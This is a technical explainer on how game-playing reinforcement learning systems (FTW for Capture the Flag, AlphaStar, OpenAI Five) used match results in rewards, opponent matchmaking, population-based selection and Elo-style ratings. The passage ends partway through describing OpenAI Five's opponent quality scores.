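# Rank-based fitness in AlphaStar, Capture the Flag and OpenAI Five league training

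## What were the three systems, and where did winning enter their training?

FTW, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are programs that learned to play competitive video games at least as well as strong human players. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, built FTW (short for "For The Win") to play the Capture the Flag mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, and AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI, an American laboratory, built OpenAI Five to play the team battle game Dota 2. Both published their work between 2018 and 2019. In each case, the developers had programs play one another, or copies of themselves, and used the games to improve them.

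Of the three systems, only Capture the Flag based an agent's fitness on its standing against its rivals. An agent is a program that observes a game and acts in it. Fitness, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology, is the measure that determines which agents are kept, copied or replaced during training. In Capture the Flag, many agents played constant matches, and the winners were copied. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also learned from winning, but in other ways.

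### The games and the results

In Capture the Flag, each of two teams has a flag at its base. A player scores by touching the enemy flag and carrying it to their own flag, which must be at its base. Players can tag opponents, who drop any flag they are carrying and return to base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents at once in two-against-two games on randomly generated maps. Each agent saw only the pixels of its own first-person view and the points it had scored, and each trained for about 450,000 games.

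Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in mixed tournaments with the agents, on maps new to both. A pair of FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Part of the gap was due to aim, as the agents hit with 80% of their tags and the humans with 48%. When the researchers discarded some of the agents' successful tags to lower their accuracy to the human range, the agents won less often, but still more often than the humans.

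Competitive StarCraft II is usually played by two people. Each commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings and require different strategies. Players begin with a small base and a few workers, gather resources, build an army and scout the enemy, whose units stay hidden unless the player's own units can see them. A player who loses every building loses the game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained networks to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. They then trained twelve agents for 44 days. During that time they stored almost 900 frozen copies of the agents, which they call players, in a pool of opponents called the league.

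Three of the twelve agents, one for each race, were the main agents, meant for the final test. They played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, and reached Grandmaster level with all three races, rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Agents that had only learned to copy humans already rated above 84% of players, and league training produced the rest of the improvement.

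In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. Heroes collect gold and experience, grow stronger and fight over a square map for about 45 minutes, until one team destroys the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that played a slightly reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts handled tasks such as buying equipment. Five copies of a single neural network controlled the team's five heroes.

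OpenAI Five trained in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, often because it was losing. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or about 99.0%. Berner and colleagues afterwards trained a second agent from scratch with the finished code. After two months, it won more than 98% of its games against the agent that had beaten OG.

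### Learning from rewards and from opponents

All three systems use reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and here a neural network stores that rule in its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. In the notation of Jaderberg and colleagues, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

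$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Vinyals and colleagues dropped the discount for AlphaStar, so that a win late in a long game was worth as much as a quick one.

The obvious reward is the result of the game, but a single win or loss gives hardly any information about which actions mattered. A Capture the Flag agent takes 4,500 actions in a match, and OpenAI Five takes about 20,000. Designers therefore often add rewards for events during the match, such as picking up a flag.

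A learner also needs an opponent. Self-play, in which an agent plays against its own current version, is convenient because the opponent stays about as strong as the learner as both improve. But it has a weakness that appears even in rock-paper-scissors.

If a win in that game scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero, which makes it a zero-sum game. Suppose an agent that always plays rock is trained against itself. Training moves it to paper, the best reply to rock. Its opponent is the same agent and now plays paper too, so training moves the agent to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it in every game, so a developer who tested only against the previous version would see only progress.

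Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Such a game may have no single best strategy to improve towards. A player can still play safely by choosing each move at random with probability one third, because no opponent can then do better than break even on average. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which defines a Nash equilibrium.

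Fictitious self-play reaches the equilibrium by training the agent against a uniform mixture of all its earlier versions instead of the latest one alone. In the example, the best reply to a history of one rock is paper. Paper is still the best reply to a history of one rock and one paper, since it wins half the games and draws the other half. Scissors becomes the better reply only after paper has piled up in the history, and later rock does again. The newest version keeps changing, but the history moves towards equal shares of rock, paper and scissors. As Vinyals and colleagues note, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The guarantee assumes that the agent finds the best reply at each round, which a neural network can only approximate in a game as large as StarCraft II.

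Both laboratories designed against the risk, though how closely the real games resemble rock-paper-scissors is an empirical question. Vinyals and colleagues write that StarCraft has a vast space of cyclic strategies. Berner and colleagues had OpenAI Five play some games against its past versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its latest self.

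Cycles also make it hard to say who is better, and the usual tool for that is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each player gets one number, fitted so that the differences between numbers predict results. In the version that Jaderberg and colleagues used, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_A - r_B)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. In Capture the Flag, the lead is the difference between the two teams' totals, found by adding up their members' ratings. Ratings can't be compared directly across the three systems. Vinyals and colleagues print the formula with $e$ in place of 10, which makes a 400-point lead worth only about 73%. OpenAI used a different scale, TrueSkill, on which random play scored 0, the version that beat OG scored 254, and a lead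 of about 8.3 meant winning 80% of games.

A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle. In a pool of rock, paper and scissors, all three get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even chance in every pairing, although each outcome is certain. The rating also depends on who else is in the pool. If a second rock is added, paper's rating rises above the others, though paper plays exactly as before. A training process that selects agents by such a rating therefore selects for success against the current population, which may differ from skill against an outsider.

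### Four places where winning can enter

Winning can affect the reward, and so what an agent learns from a game. It can affect the choice of opponents, and so which games the agent plays. It can also decide which agents survive, with one agent's parameters replacing another's. Finally, it can be used to evaluate the agents after training, when it no longer affects them. The table compares the three systems on these four uses of winning.

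| Where winning can enter | Capture the Flag (FTW) | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Game events such as captures and tags, which each agent weighted in its own way; nothing for the result itself | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, plus rewards for following human strategies | 5 points for a win, among many rewards for events during the game |
| Choice of opponents | Mostly agents with a similar Elo rating | Current agents and frozen players, with win rates guiding much of the choice | Itself in 80% of games, its past versions in 20% |
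| Survival of agents | An agent with too low an estimated chance of beating another copied that agent | No replacement by rivals; win rates helped to time the freezing of some copies | A single line of agents, with no rivals to replace it |
| Final evaluation | Tournaments with humans and scripted bots | Rating on Battle.net | Match against OG, then four days of public games |

In Capture the Flag, the FTW agents learned from an internal reward, each agent's own weighting of 13 kinds of game event, such as captures and tags. This reward did not include the match result. Jaderberg and colleagues had tried a version in which an agent played itself and was rewarded only for the result, and it learned nothing. The system instead used match results for matchmaking and selection. It estimated each agent's chance of beating another from these results, and an agent that compared badly took over the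 better agent's policy and internal reward. The game events and winning are closely related in practice, since the team with more captures wins.

AlphaStar is nearly the reverse. The result of the game was the main reward, and an agent that lost kept its parameters and went on learning from its losses. Vinyals and colleagues used win rates to choose opponents and to decide when to freeze copies of the exploiters, which were agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. A frozen copy joined the league once the exploiter had beaten its targets in more than 70% of games, or when a time limit ran out. Copies of the main agents were stored on a fixed schedule. Freezing preserved an opponent for later games but did not copy one agent's parameters into another. Some exploiters were reset to their starting point, the network trained on human games, right after they succeeded, whereas a process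 that bred from its winners would have passed their parameters on.

OpenAI Five had one line of agents, which trained against itself and its own past versions, so there was little question of which agents survived. The agent met past versions less often as it learned to beat them. Relative skill did have some influence on which changes lasted. The developers altered the network, the game version and the training settings many times during the run, and they tracked the agent's TrueSkill rating against a pool of reference agents. When the rating fell while they were phasing in a new action, they went back and tried again more slowly. This was a kind of selection, made by people between versions of one agent. Berner and colleagues describe no automatic rule that copied a stronger agent over a weaker one.

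## How did Capture the Flag decide which agents survived?

DeepMind used population-based training (PBT) to decide which Capture the Flag agents survived. PBT trains many agents at once and replaces weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings a developer normally fixes before training starts, such as how far each update may move a network's parameters. PBT makes random changes to the copied hyperparameters, so they can improve during training (DeepMind, 2017).

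In those first uses, DeepMind scored each run independently of the others. It scored image-generating networks on their images, and agents playing the arcade game Ms Pacman on the reward they collected. In Capture the Flag, the score came from matches between members of the population, so an agent could lose its place because its rivals had improved, even if it played no worse than before.

### Two levels of training

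The inner level of training was ordinary reinforcement learning. In the notation of Jaderberg and colleagues, slightly simplified, each agent $p$ adjusted its policy $\pi_p$ to maximise

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid \mathbf{w}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right].$$

Here $\rho_{p,t}$ is the game's signal to agent $p$ at step $t$, which shows whether one of the 13 game events has just happened. The internal reward $\mathbf{w}_p$ is a table with a number for each event. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the maps, teammates and opponents the agent meets.

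The agents took 15 steps a second, and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so an event a minute away counted roughly one eight-thousandth as much as an immediate one. An agent trained this way can learn to pick up a nearby flag, but it learns almost nothing from a result that arrives after five minutes.

The outer level brought the result back in. It changed the internal reward and the hyperparameters, written $\phi_p$, to maximise

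$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p, \phi_p \mid \boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{P}\left(\text{the team of } \pi_p^{\mathbf{w},\phi} \text{ wins}\right)\right],$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the whole population and $\pi_p^{\mathbf{w},\phi}$ is the policy that the inner level produces with those rewards and hyperparameters. A coin toss decides ties. Suppose that one agent's table gives a large reward for tagging opponents and another's gives a large reward for returning a dropped flag. The inner level makes each agent better at collecting its own rewards, and the outer level favours whichever agent wins more matches as a result.

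The outer objective is relative, meaning that it scores an agent by comparing its results with its rivals'. In every match one team wins and the other loses, so the population cannot raise its overall share of wins, however well its agents learn to play. Progress can be measured only against outside players, so Jaderberg and colleagues added humans and scripted bots to their evaluations. They typically fixed one bot's rating at 1,000 as a reference point for the others.

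*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), published on DeepMind's website, states that the agents had to learn everything from one signal per match, whether their team had won. This is true only of the outer level. The inner level received a signal at each of the 13 events. The researchers made the initial rewards positive for what the agent and its teammate achieved, and negative for being tagged and for the opponents' successes with the flag. They drew only the initial sizes at random, between 0.1 and 10.

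### Ratings and matchmaking

Jaderberg and colleagues compared agents by their estimated chance of winning. Thirty agents can form 82,215 different two-against-two matches, too many to test each one repeatedly while the agents keep changing. The researchers therefore updated each agent's Elo rating from the results of its training games, then estimated a team's chance of winning by adding up each team's ratings and putting the two sums into the Elo formula. The best ratings are those that make the observed results most probable, with a draw counted as half a win.

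The ratings also determined who played whom. For each game, the system drew one agent $\pi_p$ at random and then three different agents from the rest of the population, each with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\left(\mathbb{P}(\pi_p \text{ beats } \pi) - 0.5\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{6}.$$

This is a normal distribution over $\pi_p$'s estimated chance of winning, centred on an even match. An agent that $\pi_p$ would beat 70% of the time was about half as likely to join the game as an equally rated one. An agent it would beat 90% of the time was about 6% as likely to join, and one it would always beat was about 1% as likely. The system then split the four agents into two teams at random, so the preference for similar skill applied to teammates as well as opponents.

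Jaderberg and colleagues wanted the result of each game to be uncertain enough for the agents to learn from it. An agent learns little about which actions were good from beating a hopeless opponent or losing to an unbeatable one. The matchmaking also meant that the ratings were based mostly on games between agents that already had similar ratings.

DeepMind's *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used nearly the same form of PBT for simulated two-against-two football, but without this preference: it drew all four players uniformly from a population of 32.

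### The copying rule

The system periodically compared each Capture the Flag agent with another, using their ratings to estimate the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. If the estimate favored one agent by a large enough margin, the system replaced the weaker agent's policy, internal reward and hyperparameters with copies of the stronger agent's, which removed the weaker version from the population.

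The threshold was 70%. With two copies on each team, the difference between the agents' ratings $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$ counts twice, so the estimated chance of the stronger agent, A, reaches 70% when

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2(\psi_A - \psi_B)/400}} = 0.7, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \psi_A - \psi_B = 200 \log_{10}\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 74.$$

Suppose agent A has a rating of 1,500 and agent B has 1,420. Two copies of A then have about a 72% chance of beating two copies of B, so B copies A. If B's rating were 1,450, A's chance would be 64%, and B would not copy A.

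The paper's wording of this rule is odd. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the losing agent copied the better one if the estimated win probability "of an agent" was less than 70%. Read literally, this threshold would hardly restrict anything, because the two agents' chances add up to 100% and at least one is always below 70%, even when the agents are equal. If the 70% applied to the agent that might copy, an agent with a 60% chance of winning would copy a rival it was expected to beat.

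In the pseudocode Liu and colleagues published for their version of the rule, an agent copies another when its own estimated chance of winning falls below 47%, so the agent that copies is always the weaker one. The most sensible reading for Capture the Flag is that the stronger agent needed an estimated chance of at least 70%, which leaves the agent that copied with 30% or less. This is an inference. Under this reading, agents within 74 points of one another were safe from replacement. If instead any small deficit was enough, as it nearly was in the football system, selection would have been more severe, with agents replacing one another far more often.

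After one agent copied another, each inherited reward or hyperparameter had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. If agent B copied agent A's reward of 2 for capturing a flag, it would usually keep the 2 but would sometimes start with 1.6 or 2.4. If the system made this draw separately for each of the 13 event rewards, about half of all copies inherited every reward unchanged. The agents' network had a fast part and a slow part, and the interval between the slow part's updates followed a different rule. It got a new random value between 5 and 19 steps.

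Multiplying a number by 0.8 or 1.2 cannot change its sign or make it zero. The outer level could therefore make a reward larger or smaller, but it could not turn an event the researchers had marked as good into a bad one or remove the event from the table.

After each exploration step, an agent waited 1,000 games before exploring again, so that it could learn with its new settings. This was roughly 0.2% of its training, which is short for a change whose benefits appear slowly. Suppose a copy begins with a slightly higher reward for returning its team's flag. It may lose more games at first, while it learns to defend, and win more later. If its rating is too low at the next comparison, the rule discards it before the benefit appears. Jaderberg and colleagues list the greedy nature of the outer optimisation among their method's limitations. PBT favours agents that are winning at the time of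 comparison, and it cannot test how a new set of rewards would affect them over a longer period.

### What the ablations showed

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions of it, a test called an ablation. The simplest version was the self-play agent, in which a single policy controlled all four players and trained on match results alone. It learned nothing from them, and its rating stayed close to that of an agent acting at random.

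A second version also played only against itself, but received the standard points of Quake III Arena, such as six for capturing a flag and one for picking it up. According to the curves that Jaderberg and colleagues published on DeepMind's website, this agent learned, but its rating levelled off below that of strong human players, while the full FTW agents passed average humans after about 100,000 games and strong humans after about 180,000. Wan (2019), on the technology news site Synced, gives final ratings of 1,600 for FTW, 1,300 for strong humans and 1,050 for average humans. By the Elo formula, a lead of 300 points per player, or 600 per team, means two FTW agents would beat two strong humans about 97% of the time.

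Two intermediate versions help separate the causes. Jaderberg and colleagues tested all the versions on a task called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. They paired each agent with a copy of itself and counted the flags the pair captured per match.

| Version | What it added to the version above it | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with standard points | (starting point) | 9 |
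| PBT with standard points | A population of agents, with matchmaking and copying | 14 |
| FTW without the fast and slow parts | Internal rewards that the outer level could change | 23 |
| Full FTW | A network with a fast and a slow part | 37 |

Every step helped, but the largest gain came from the network's design, which is unrelated to selection. In the step from 9 to 14, the agents gained a variety of teammates and opponents, hyperparameters that could improve during training, and the chance to copy a better policy. No version trained a population of agents without copying, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of selection.

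The increase from 14 to 23 is the best evidence that the outer level's changes to the rewards helped. But the standard points give nothing for seven of the 13 events, including being tagged and the opponents' captures, whereas the internal rewards started with a value for all 13. Part of the gain may have come from these additional signals, and testing this would have required a version with 13 random but fixed rewards. Fetch also tests only navigation and cooperation, not defending a flag or tagging an opponent.

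### Where a single rating fails

The copying rule compares two agents through their ratings, without looking at how the two did against each other. This works as long as one number per agent can predict the results. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), worked out when that is possible. Let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$, with no probability equal to 0 or 1. Elo ratings can reproduce all the probabilities only if every group of three agents satisfies

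$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} + \log\frac{p_{jk}}{p_{kj}} + \log\frac{p_{ki}}{p_{ik}} = 0.$$

Under Elo, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C about 84% of the time. If A beats C only 72% of the time, the order of the three agents is still clear, but no set of Elo ratings fits the results. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) examines this kind of failure in games that are transitive but whose results do not add up as the formula requires. In a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, Elo also gets the order wrong. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most real games as a mixture of transitive and cyclic parts, so the practical question is how large the cyclic part is.

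Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from Go, with two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and another program, Zen. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to these and five other programs gave the value version a 41% chance of beating the policy version. Because that is below the football system's threshold of 47%, the value version would have copied a program it usually beat.

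The same error can remove a specialist, an agent that beats only certain rivals. Suppose ten agents play matches in which each team is two copies of one agent, and every pair of agents meets equally often. Eight are ordinary and win half their matches against one another. The ninth, the leader, beats each ordinary agent 80% of the time. The tenth, a specialist, beats each ordinary agent only 30% of the time but beats the leader 90% of the time.

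Balduzzi and colleagues prove that fitted Elo ratings match each agent's total wins but ignore which opponents it beat. The specialist wins about 37% of its matches overall, so it gets the same low rating as an agent that wins 37% of the time against every opponent. The fitted ratings give the leader about an 80% chance of beating the specialist. Because this is above 70%, the specialist copies the leader, even though it actually beats the leader 90% of the time. The population loses the only agent that could expose the leader's weakness, and the leader's rating goes up.

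Copying can also help the specialist, if the specialist survives long enough. If four of the ordinary agents copy the leader before the specialist's turn, the specialist has five opponents that it beats 90% of the time. Its overall share of wins rises to 63%, against 59% for each of the five leaders, so it has the highest rating in the population without having changed. In rock-paper-scissors, adding a second rock raises paper's rating in the same way, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that this effect can cause problems in PBT. In this example, the order of the comparisons determines whether the specialist disappears or takes over.

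*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out that the Capture the Flag method of adding up teammates' ratings is suitable only if skill is transitive within teams as well as between them. An agent that defends its base very well but rarely attacks may win often next to a good attacker and earn a high rating, while a team of two such defenders would capture hardly any flags. The system drew four different agents for every training game, so no agent ever had itself as a teammate. The copying rule nevertheless compared agents by the estimated result of a match between teams of two copies, which exposed it to this error.

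It is hard to tell how much any of this affected the FTW agents. Their ratings reflected more than success within the population, because the agents also beat humans and scripted bots that had played no part in their training. This suggests that the game has a large transitive component, but the rising Elo curves don't rule out cycles among the 30 agents.

In their experiments on football, a similar game, Liu and colleagues ran a tournament between ten teams from several training schemes and found three whose results they describe as non-transitive. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against team B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Because these figures include draws, they are weaker evidence of a cycle than win rates would be.

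*Re-evaluating Evaluation* had already proposed two better measures. One is a version of Elo that gives each player several numbers instead of one, and it identified the more likely winner in all three Go pairings. The other, Nash averaging, finds a mixture of agents that no other mixture can beat on average and scores every agent against it. Adding a second copy of rock to a pool of rock, paper and scissors doesn't change the scores, because the two rocks share rock's third of the mixture. Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging to choose the opponents for their final tests, but they still used Elo during training to decide which agents should copy others.

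## How did AlphaStar and OpenAI Five choose which opponents to train against?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used the results of games to choose an agent's next opponent. An agent that kept losing to an opponent usually met that opponent more often. In Capture the Flag, an agent with poor results could lose its place in the population.

Both teams mixed in past opponents to avoid the cycles and forgetting of plain self-play. In earlier experiments with simulated bodies, reported in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), agents that trained only against the latest version of their opponent did worst. An ant-like body did best when its opponents were drawn evenly from the whole training history, and a humanoid body did best with opponents from the more recent half.

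Fictitious self-play (FSP) draws opponents evenly from all past players. This guards against forgetting but becomes wasteful as the agent improves. Suppose a league holds 100 frozen players, and the agent beats 90 of them 99% of the time and the other ten 60% of the time. Under FSP, 90% of its games are against players it almost always beats. AlphaStar's learning method compares each result with a predicted result, so a nearly certain win hardly changes the policy. Vinyals and colleagues say they replaced FSP because of this waste, and DeepMind's 2019 website post *AlphaStar* adds that even FSP had not produced strong agents in StarCraft II.

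### Prioritized fictitious self-play

AlphaStar's replacement, prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), also draws opponents from the past, but the odds depend on how often the agent beats each of them. If agent $A$ is learning and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of frozen players it might meet, the probability that it plays $B$ is

$$\frac{f(\mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(\mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

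The function $f$ turns a win rate into a weight, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $f$ gave every opponent the same weight, the formula would reduce to FSP. With $x$ as the learner's win rate, Vinyals and colleagues used two weightings:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x).$$

The hard weighting, which was the default, gives the most games to the opponents that beat the learner most often. The variance weighting is highest when the learner's win rate $x$ is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. It gets its name because $x(1-x)$ is the variance of a game's result, a measure of how uncertain the result is, when a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

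For example, an agent might beat its three possible opponents 95%, 60% and 20% of the time. Under the hard weighting with $p = 2$, the opponents' weights are $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Dividing each weight by the total of 0.8025 gives the shares in the table, which also lists the shares for other values of $p$.

| Weighting | Opponent beaten 95% of the time | Opponent beaten 60% of the time | Opponent beaten 20% of the time |
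|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (FSP) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Hard, $p = 0.5$ | 13% | 36% | 51% |
| Hard, $p = 2$ | 0.3% | 20% | 80% |
| Hard, $p = 10$ | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Variance | 11% | 54% | 36% |

Vinyals and colleagues describe $p$ only as a positive number that controls how widely the games are spread. An open-source reimplementation of the league, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses $p = 2$ for its main agents.

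The hard weighting gives the largest weight to opponents that always beat the learner, but the learner gains as little from certain defeats as from certain wins. Vinyals and colleagues therefore switched to the variance weighting for struggling main agents and for the main exploiters. The preference for even matches in Capture the Flag had the same purpose. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for using PFSP, arguing that FSP wastes time on past versions that are too weak or too strong to learn from.

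PFSP uses the win rate for each pair of players, so it avoids the errors that a single Elo rating can cause. In the earlier example of ten agents, the specialist copied the leader, which it usually beat, because the specialist's Elo rating was low. If the leader drew its opponents by PFSP with $p = 2$, it would play about 72% of its games against the specialist.

The method needs accurate win rates, but the hard weighting makes them difficult to collect. An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero, so PFSP never matches the two again. If the agent later lost the ability to beat that opponent, PFSP games wouldn't show it. Vinyals and colleagues therefore ran separate evaluation games to keep the table of win rates up to date.

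*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) addresses the problem by changing how opponents are drawn. It assigns 90% of the selection probability by variance weighting and divides the other 10% equally among all opponents. It also estimates each win rate cautiously from the last 32 games, so 32 straight wins count as a win rate of about 97% and the opponent keeps some weight.

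AlphaStar's main agents played 35% of their games in self-play, including games between the current main agents of all three races. In another 50%, PFSP chose their opponents from all past players in the league. In the remaining 15%, PFSP chose from past main exploiters and older main agents that the learner could no longer beat. When there were no such opponents, these games also became self-play. Main agents therefore played 50% to 65% of their games against frozen players.

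### From the average opponent to the worst one

FSP trains an agent to do well on average against its opponents, an objective Vinyals and colleagues call max–avg. They argue that the hard weighting is a smooth approximation of max–min, which means doing as well as possible against the agent's hardest opponent. An agent with a high average may still be easy to exploit, especially in a game with many cycles.

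A short calculation shows where the approximation comes from. Leaving aside draws and AlphaStar's extra rewards, training against opponent $i$ pushes the policy in the direction that raises the win rate $x_i$, written $\nabla x_i$. With opponents drawn by the hard weighting, the average push is proportional to

$$\sum_i (1-x_i)^p \, \nabla x_i = -\frac{1}{p+1} \, \nabla \sum_i (1-x_i)^{p+1}.$$

PFSP reduces the sum of the agent's loss rates, each raised to the power $p+1$. At $p = 0$, this is the same as raising the average win rate. As $p$ grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, so the agent improves mainly against the opponent it loses to most often.

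The difference matters most for a strong counter-strategy that few players use. Suppose the league has 100 players. The agent beats 99 of them 90% of the time, but beats the last one, which has found an exploit, only 10% of the time. The agent could learn a defence that raises this 10% to 60% but lowers its win rate against each of the other 99 by one percentage point.

Under FSP the defence is not worth learning, because it lowers the average win rate from 89.2% to 88.7%. The agent also meets the exploit in only 1% of its games, so it has few chances to find the defence. Under the hard weighting with $p = 2$, the exploit makes up 45% of the games, and the defence reduces the sum of cubed loss rates from 0.83 to 0.20. Vinyals and colleagues argue more generally that an agent trained against a uniform mixture can ignore exploits because they are rare.

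The approximation is loose at $p = 2$, since the 99 weaker players still account for 55% of the games. It also covers only the opponents in the league. PFSP can match an agent against a player that has found a counter-strategy, but it cannot produce new ones, which is why AlphaStar also had exploiters.

### Self-play learned fastest but forgot most

Vinyals and colleagues tested four ways of choosing opponents. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of test agents, playing about 11,000 games for each rating. Seventeen of the test agents followed hand-picked strategies, such as building flying units early, and the other 40 were early players from the full league, half main agents and half league exploiters. To measure forgetting, the researchers took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

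| Choice of opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

PFSP alone rated 130 points above FSP, which fits the argument about wasted games. Vinyals and colleagues also report that PFSP did better than FSP on every other measure they tried, including how exploitable the agents were and how the two populations fared when each played its best mixture of agents against the other.

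Self-play, which PFSP was meant to improve on, rated much higher than either. Adding PFSP to self-play raised the rating by only 21 points, which means winning about 51% of games by the formula Vinyals and colleagues published, or 53% by the usual Elo formula. PFSP helped more with retaining the ability to beat past versions. Averaged over training, the self-play agent lost slightly more often than it won against its most difficult past version, while the agent trained with both methods won 71% of such games.

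The agent may not have needed prioritized sampling to avoid forgetting, since FSP and PFSP protected against it almost equally well, at 69% and 70%. The ablation did not test a mixture of self-play and plain FSP, so it supports adding past opponents to self-play more strongly than it supports choosing them by win rate.

The experiment was also much smaller than AlphaStar's real training. It used one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and ran for 10 billion steps. That would take a little over two days at the 50,000 steps a second that Vinyals and colleagues report for each agent in the league, whereas the full run took 44 days. Main agents in the full league stored a copy every 2 billion steps. If the ablation kept to that schedule, each agent had only about five past versions that it could forget how to beat. A longer run might have given self-play more time to go round in cycles,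 and it would have filled FSP's history with more opponents too weak to be useful.

The leagues in this test contained only main agents. Without exploiters, they probably had few of the rare, strong counter-strategies that the hard weighting was designed to catch. The results are therefore little evidence for or against the max–min argument.

### Did the main agents go round in cycles?

The full league gives better evidence about cycling. At each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the Nash distribution of the players stored so far, which is the mixture that is hardest to exploit. If the league kept cycling through rock, paper and scissors, old players would stay in the mixture, because it would always have to include all three strategies. If every new player beat all the earlier ones, the mixture would contain only the newest player.

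Most of the weight in the league's Nash distribution was on recent players. Player 40, for example, entered the distribution when it joined the league on day 20 of training and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it completely. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that there was little forgetting or cycling.

They also counted the cycles of three players in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 such cycles included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

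Part of this gap exists because the league had far more groups with exploiters in them. Almost 900 players can form about 120 million groups of three. If player 40 joined on day 20, each main agent stored about two copies a day, which makes roughly 260 main players by the end, or about 3 million groups. Even allowing for this, cycles were far more common in groups that included an exploiter. By this estimate, they occurred in about one in 40 of those groups and in one in 15,000 groups of main agents.

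So the league contained many cyclic strategies, but the main agents mostly learned to beat older players without falling into cycles themselves. It is uncertain how much PFSP contributed to this, because the main agents also trained against exploiters and received a penalty for moving too far from human play, and either could have helped. The Nash distribution is also limited to strategies that some player in the league had learned. A human might know a counter-strategy that would bring an old player back into the mixture.

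### OpenAI Five's quality scores

For the 20% of games that OpenAI Five played against its past versions, Berner and colleagues gave each version a quality score, $q_i$. The system then used a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

Only the differences between scores matter. A version whose score is 1 point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

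Every 10 iterations of training, the system added a copy of the current agent to the pool and gave it the highest score of any version there. If the current agent then lost to a past version, that version's score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the system lowered the past version's score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N P_i}, \qquad \eta = 0.01,$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions in the pool.

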